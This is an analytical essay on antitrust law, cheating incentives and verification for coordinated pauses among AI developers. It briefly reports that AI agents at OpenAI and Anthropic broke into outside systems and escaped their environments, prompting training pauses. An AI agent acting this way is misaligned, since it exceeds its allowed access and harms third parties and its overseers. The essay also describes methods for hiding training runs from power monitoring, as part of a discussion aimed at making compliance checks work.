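Fear of China is another reason not to slow down, and an American antitrust exemption would not remove that fear. Anthropic was worried about Chinese competition long before it asked for a waiver. In January 2025, Amodei co-wrote an article calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic cited its Mythos model in arguing for stricter export controls and laws against distillation, according to *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, a critical account in The Algorithmic Bridge. These measures would protect Anthropic's sales, but they would also give American developers a longer lead and so more room to slow down together.

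The US government has made the same argument about China. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A developer that joined a pause after that would be defying the administration, even if antitrust law allowed it.

Anthropic has faced consequences for such defiance. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed. A district court found in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not the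 pace of AI. However, Anthropic also warned investors of "political backlash" over its safety positions more generally, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The administration evidently accepts some delays when it imposes them itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

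### Promises that a company makes alone

Any of these motives could keep a developer from cooperating, but so could antitrust law. One way to separate their effects from the law's is to look at safety limits that a company sets for itself, since Section 1 does not apply without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten such limits with their competitors in mind.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the company relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, but does not show that it had already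 relaxed its requirements in response.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this a collective action problem because, if the company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

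Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". It loosened the promise because it expected rivals to do less, rather than because a particular rival had done so. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It gave up a promise about future models, which would have become a burden only if it had fallen behind on safety.

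Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements. For example, experts at the research organization RAND considered the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Antitrust law was not among Anthropic's reasons, although the company had raised it with regulators in 2023. If the law had been the main obstacle to a joint approach, this would have been a natural place to mention it.

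### The training pauses of 2026

Each company slowed down alone in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

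That last expense continues after the pause ends. OpenAI accepted it without any promise that Anthropic or Google would do the same. In late September it paused training again after another escape.

On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

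These pauses count against the claims that no developer can risk slowing down alone and that the companies' talk of safety is empty. But both companies had an urgent reason of their own to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. Of the four quantities, B was large for the company itself and C was limited. OpenAI kept working on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing the pause. A company that will stop for two weeks to repair its test environments may still refuse to give up six months of progress to protect everyone else.

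### Legal risks taken for profit

Technology companies have ignored antitrust law when an agreement was profitable enough. Between 2005 and 2009, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar made secret agreements, mostly in pairs, not to approach one another's employees with job offers. This made it easier to keep skilled engineers without raising their pay.

Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, knew the arrangement was risky. In an email that later became evidence, he wrote that he preferred to tell competitors about Google's no-recruiting rules verbally, to avoid "a paper trail over which we can be sued later". In 2007, Steve Jobs of Apple proposed a similar agreement to Ed Colligan, who ran the phone maker Palm. Colligan refused and told him it was "likely illegal".

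The Justice Department sued the six companies in 2010, and they settled at once by promising to stop. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled it for $415 million, which Judge Lucy Koh approved in 2015 after rejecting an earlier settlement of $324.5 million as too low. The $415 million was less than 14% of the employees' lost pay, which their expert had estimated at more than $3 billion. If a jury had accepted that estimate, the companies could have owed over $9 billion after trebling.

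A critic can fairly compare these agreements with a coordinated pause, since both are agreements between rivals that a court might condemn per se. Google signed several of these agreements and is now one of the companies said to be held back from a pause. Its managers accepted the legal risk when the agreements saved money.

The recruiting agreements show that companies can put profit ahead of their fear of antitrust law, but they don't show that today's developers are pretending to be afraid. The agreements were secret, which made them less likely to end in court than a publicly announced pause, so L was probably smaller for them. Google may also have become more careful after the agreements cost it money, particularly since the Justice Department announced in 2016 that it would prosecute such agreements as crimes. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when the companies made those agreements.

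### Why refusing to slow down alone proves little

Developers have a good reason not to stop on their own. A company that would gladly join a general slowdown may refuse to slow down alone, because it would lose customers to its rivals and barely reduce the danger. If antitrust law prevents a general slowdown, the law is also part of the reason the company does nothing.

Suppose two developers would each gain 10 in added safety from slowing down together, but only 2 from slowing down alone, because everyone else would continue. Suppose also that each would lose twice as much business by slowing down alone as by slowing down together. A developer acting alone has no partner who might cheat and no agreement to defend in court, so D and L are both zero.

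| Developer | Slow down alone | Join an agreement now | Join with an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back by antitrust law | 2 − 12 = −10 | 10 − 6 − 3 − 2 = −1 | 10 − 6 − 3 = +1 |
| Held back by lost business | 2 − 24 = −22 | 10 − 12 − 3 − 2 = −7 | 10 − 12 − 3 = −5 |

Both developers refuse to slow down alone, so a critic can't use that refusal to tell them apart. Both also stay out of an agreement under current law, but only the first would join if Congress passed an exemption.

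Anthropic's documents fit the reply fairly well. Its safety policy commits it to some measures only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking them too. After its training pause, it published a post, quoted by Nolan, that called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The word "lawful" suggests that its lawyers had antitrust in mind.

The reply does not excuse everything, because some safety measures work even if nobody else adopts them. A developer that monitors its own agents, for example, makes them less likely to break into a hospital's computers. The reply also doesn't justify opposing rules that would bind competitors too. Axios reported that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. OpenAI may have wanted a single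 federal law instead of many state ones, and it has backed federal bills that would require audits. But if it opposed the state bills because audits are expensive, antitrust law was not the reason.

### Evidence that would separate the two

Internal documents, and especially their dates, would be the best evidence of whether antitrust law prevented a joint delay. If executives rejected the delay because of a sales forecast and consulted a lawyer afterwards, the law was not the reason. If they approved it and then dropped it after legal advice, the law probably was. The subscribers' lawsuit could force the disclosure of some of these documents. Companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice secret, but not an ordinary forecast of lost sales, so a court might see more evidence of the commercial reasons than of the legal ones.

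A developer could also tell Congress what kind of model it would hold back, for how long, and which competitors a law would have to bind. This would carry little antitrust risk because it is lobbying. A company that wanted to slow down would have good reason to be this specific, so vagueness could be a sign that it was using the law as an excuse.

Finally, outsiders can watch how a developer responds when a rival slows down for its own reasons. If fear of losing customers to that rival keeps the developer from slowing down, it should become more willing to wait, and it can lawfully do so as long as it decides alone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released Astra in the same week that Anthropic disclosed its training pause. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI was not just waiting for others to slow down, because OpenAI had probably set the release date before it heard the news, and Google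 had not announced a pause.

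## Whether rivals could trust and check a safety agreement

A developer that waits because its rival is waiting needs to know that the rival really is waiting. Uncertainty about this is the source of D, the loss a developer expects from a partner's cheating. If Congress exempted safety agreements from antitrust law, L would fall to almost nothing, but developers would still need to know whether their rivals were complying.

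### When cheating pays

Suppose several developers promise to train no new models for six months. One of them could gain 4, in the same invented units as before, by training in secret. If the others found out, it would keep the 4 but lose 10, perhaps through a fine and the loss of their cooperation. If the chance of detection is p, its expected gain from cheating is 4 − 10p, which is a gain of 1 when p is 30% and a loss of 1 when p is 50%. The penalty deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 40%.

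Longer secret projects are also easier to deter. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a project in any month, they will catch a six-month project 47% of the time, which is enough to deter it, but a three-month project only 27% of the time.

Later punishment deters cheating less if the cheater gains a lasting lead. Suppose the secret model speeds up the company's research so much that the gain from cheating is 12 instead of 4. The company would then cheat even if it knew the others would find out. The penalty may also shrink, because the others' main threat is to resume training themselves, which does little harm to a company they can no longer catch.

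Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have both paused, one six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project could advance faster the later it starts. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six, which leaves the leader little time to notice and respond. More monitoring can make up for this, but in Gan's main example the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after almost 19 months. Halving that cost extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

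These numbers are illustrative, and a six-month pause would end well before the limit. But Gan also finds that evenly matched rivals are harder to police. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are probably closer to one another than the leading American developer is to its Chinese rivals, so an agreement among the three would need especially good checks.

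### What the companies say they need

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says the company expects to slow down or pause if others verifiably do, and explains why it set that condition. The essay reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May, and warns that AI may eventually build its successors without people.

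Favaro and Clark think a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The developers would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Favaro and Clark think training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the incentive to cheat would be enormous because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

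Anthropic's conditional promise requires nothing of it until someone builds a system for checking compliance. A company could therefore use the lack of verification as an excuse, just as it could use antitrust law. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the essay appeared days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. The timing raises suspicion, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic also promised to help build such a system, and its work on that will be better evidence.

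Employees of several developers addressed this subject on July 28 in "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that the subscribers' lawsuit cites. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

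The statement does not mention verification by name, although tools for pacing would be of little use without it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a signatory, wrote separately that the world needs the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". According to Nolan, experts say the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening.

The statement does not mention antitrust law either. The short list of obstacles that employees agreed on cites competitive pressure and missing tools. Another signatory from OpenAI, Geoff Penington, did say that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues, so people inside the company had thought of the subject.

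### Checking training runs

A model's release is the easiest thing to check, because customers notice it. Training happens out of sight, but it uses electricity in a recognizable pattern. In each step of a large training run, the chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Answering users' questions doesn't produce such a regular pattern.

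Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of a single Nvidia H200 chip 930 times, for five seconds each. From these recordings they could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to their system. However, an inspector would have trouble attaching a probe to every chip in a large data center.

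*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that needs only one power meter for a whole facility. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, checking every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest company.

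The researchers then tested eight ways of hiding training. The most successful, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute checks. When the researchers combined a full day of readings, they still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Small-scale tests suggested that a developer cheating this way would need 93% to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model.

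An 87% chance of detection is far above the 40% in the earlier example, and the extra computing power would reduce the cheat's gain. But Kimpson and colleagues simulated the electricity data because they had none from a real facility, and other work with a similar rhythm can look like training on the meter.

Inspectors could also read the sensors built into the chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari in which this method identified training with 98.2% accuracy. When the operator disguised the work, accuracy in the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also requires inspectors to trust equipment that the operator controls.

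Even a good meter is useless if a company can cheat by training in a data center that nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a hidden site would have to be before outsiders could find it. A site with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually recognize. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hotel or hospital. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-meter container.

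Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner actively conceals it. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. More work could probably identify most of the remaining owners, but on the order of a million chips might stay unaccounted for. Tracking new chips is more promising, because only a few companies can make them.

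Hidden sites are a greater worry in an agreement between countries than in one between American companies. OpenAI would have to hide a large data center from its lenders, its electricity supplier and its own accountants, with no intelligence service to help it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the checks are technically possible, and warn that legal and commercial barriers may cause trouble sooner than technical ones.

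All these methods also depend on a clear line between training a model and using it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests this line may become unreliable as companies improve models by giving them more computing power while they answer. A developer could then obey a ban on large training runs and still make its AI considerably more capable.

### Checking research inside a company

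Meters cannot show what a company does with a model it has already trained. In early December 2026, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. Meters would not reveal whether a company had broken this rule, so someone would have to see which models its researchers were using.

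Research is harder still to check, because a good idea may need very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors are more likely to notice the much larger experiments that researchers usually need to learn whether an idea works at full scale.

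Scher lists 28 possible measures, and some have worked in other fields:

- Resident inspectors have watched daily operations at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. They receive 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.
- Treaty inspectors may demand to see any site at short notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no country has ever used this right.

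Other measures on the list are not ready. In one, an AI system would read all of a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the company had shown the system everything and that nobody had tricked it.

Whistleblowers are probably the best protection today against a large secret project, because hundreds of employees might know about it. They will become less useful as AI does more of the research. Ten people directing thousands of AI agents could keep a secret that 500 engineers could not, and the agents can't collect a reward for whistleblowing. Scher notes that this change also has an advantage, because people will object less to constant surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers.

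Developers have accepted outside evaluators more readily than any other check. Amodei's September plan would give these evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Elham Tabassi of Brookings says such auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish the details (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The auditors promised under the White House accord have a similar weakness, since they have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

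An evaluator whom Anthropic chooses and can dismiss may improve safety at Anthropic, but OpenAI would have less reason to rely on that evaluator's word when deciding whether to stop its own training. A shared inspector whom no single company could dismiss would be more convincing.

### Rivals with reasons for distrust

Leading developers have taken their disputes to court. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In 2025 his company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. The same year, xAI brought an antitrust suit against OpenAI and Apple over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones. OpenAI therefore has to consider that a partner in a safety agreement might later sue it and use what the partner learned through the agreement.

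In September, the leaders set these feuds aside within nine hours and endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But an endorsement requires no trust, because nobody loses anything if the others don't mean it.

People outside these companies also distrust their plans. In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the developer with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it that way (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. His rule would limit the leader's advantage, but it would be as hard to check as Amodei's waiting period.

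Personal distrust makes an agreement harder to negotiate but doesn't rule it out. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while each expected the other to cheat if it could. Good inspection can substitute for trust, though rivals on worse terms need better inspection.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement also has to survive competition from companies that don't join. Congress could bind Meta and SpaceXAI by law, but not Chinese developers.

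Huamani and Chan report that Amodei has ranked, by difficulty, the agreements that might include China. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still, and a full pause the hardest. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the necessary international coordination "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

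American developers may still be able to slow down a little even if China does not. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The 81% comes from fitting the model to an assumed scenario rather than from measurement, but the reasoning suggests that an American delay of a month or two would not immediately give China the lead.

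A long slowdown would be more dangerous. In the same model, some limits on American development reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by American AI but increase the risk for the whole world. They give the trailing country time to catch up when both countries' systems are already very powerful.

### How checking an agreement helps to prove it in court

Antitrust law makes the cheating problem worse because, as Felstead pointed out, the terms that make a pause hold also help a plaintiff prove the agreement in court, each in a different way.

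| Part of the agreement | How it discourages cheating | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits on training | Members know what counts as cheating | The text shows what rivals agreed to withhold |
| Notices of failed tests and planned runs | Members can respond quickly | The notices show that rivals discussed future products |
| Audits and meter readings | They raise the chance of detection | The records show how long the delay lasted, which helps to calculate damages |
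| Penalties | They make cheating expensive | They show a commitment, which rules out a defense of separate decisions |

A vague understanding with no records would be harder to prove but easier to break. Companies that write strict terms to reduce D therefore increase L.

The law can also weaken the penalties. American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise if that would carry out a restraint the Sherman Act forbids. If a court found a pause unlawful, the other members probably could not collect a fine from a company that broke it. They could still resume training, since each may decide that alone. Suppose the cheat loses 3 when they resume, compared with 10 under the full penalty. It gains 4 from secret training, so it would cheat even if the others were certain to find out.

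Legal caution also limits the contact that builds trust. Engineers who have worked with a rival's safety team are better able to judge whether a strange meter reading is a fault or a sign of cheating. If lawyers forbid casual calls, the engineers will know less about each other and may become more suspicious. Distrust also adds to the legal risk, because a member that expects the agreement to collapse has reason to settle early with plaintiffs and hand over its records.

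Good technical design can ease part of this conflict. An outside inspector could tell each company only whether the others have kept to the limit, without revealing their plans or release dates. This would protect trade secrets and remove the plaintiff's argument that the companies used the checks to exchange business information. But the companies would still have an agreement to hold back products, and using an inspector doesn't reliably remove the antitrust risk it creates.

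### Which obstacle would have to go first

Antitrust law would have to change before companies could agree to a short delay in releasing models, such as a month. Everyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale, so they would not need inspectors, and a month is too short for Chinese developers to gain much. If the companies can also bear the lost sales, the fear of a lawsuit may be the last serious obstacle.

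Better checks should come before an antitrust exemption for agreements that limit training or the internal use of models. Without them, an exemption would only let companies sign promises they have no good way to rely on. The checks will probably also take longer to develop than a statute would to write. Favaro and Clark point out that earlier arms control systems took decades to build.

A single developer can begin this work by letting outsiders meter its data centers, without waiting for Congress or agreeing to anything with a rival. Kimpson and colleagues relied on simulated electricity data, but any large developer could give researchers real measurements with confidential details removed. A company that says it would pause if it could check on its rivals has little excuse for refusing.

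A pause lasting years would depend above all on the United States and China. If their governments reached an agreement, they would presumably have to impose it on their companies by law, which would also remove the antitrust problem. They could threaten violators with prison, and Scher speculates that criminal penalties would cut the banned research to 1–10% of its former level. A private agreement has no comparable deterrent, so an antitrust waiver would help much more with a month's delay than with a pause of several years.
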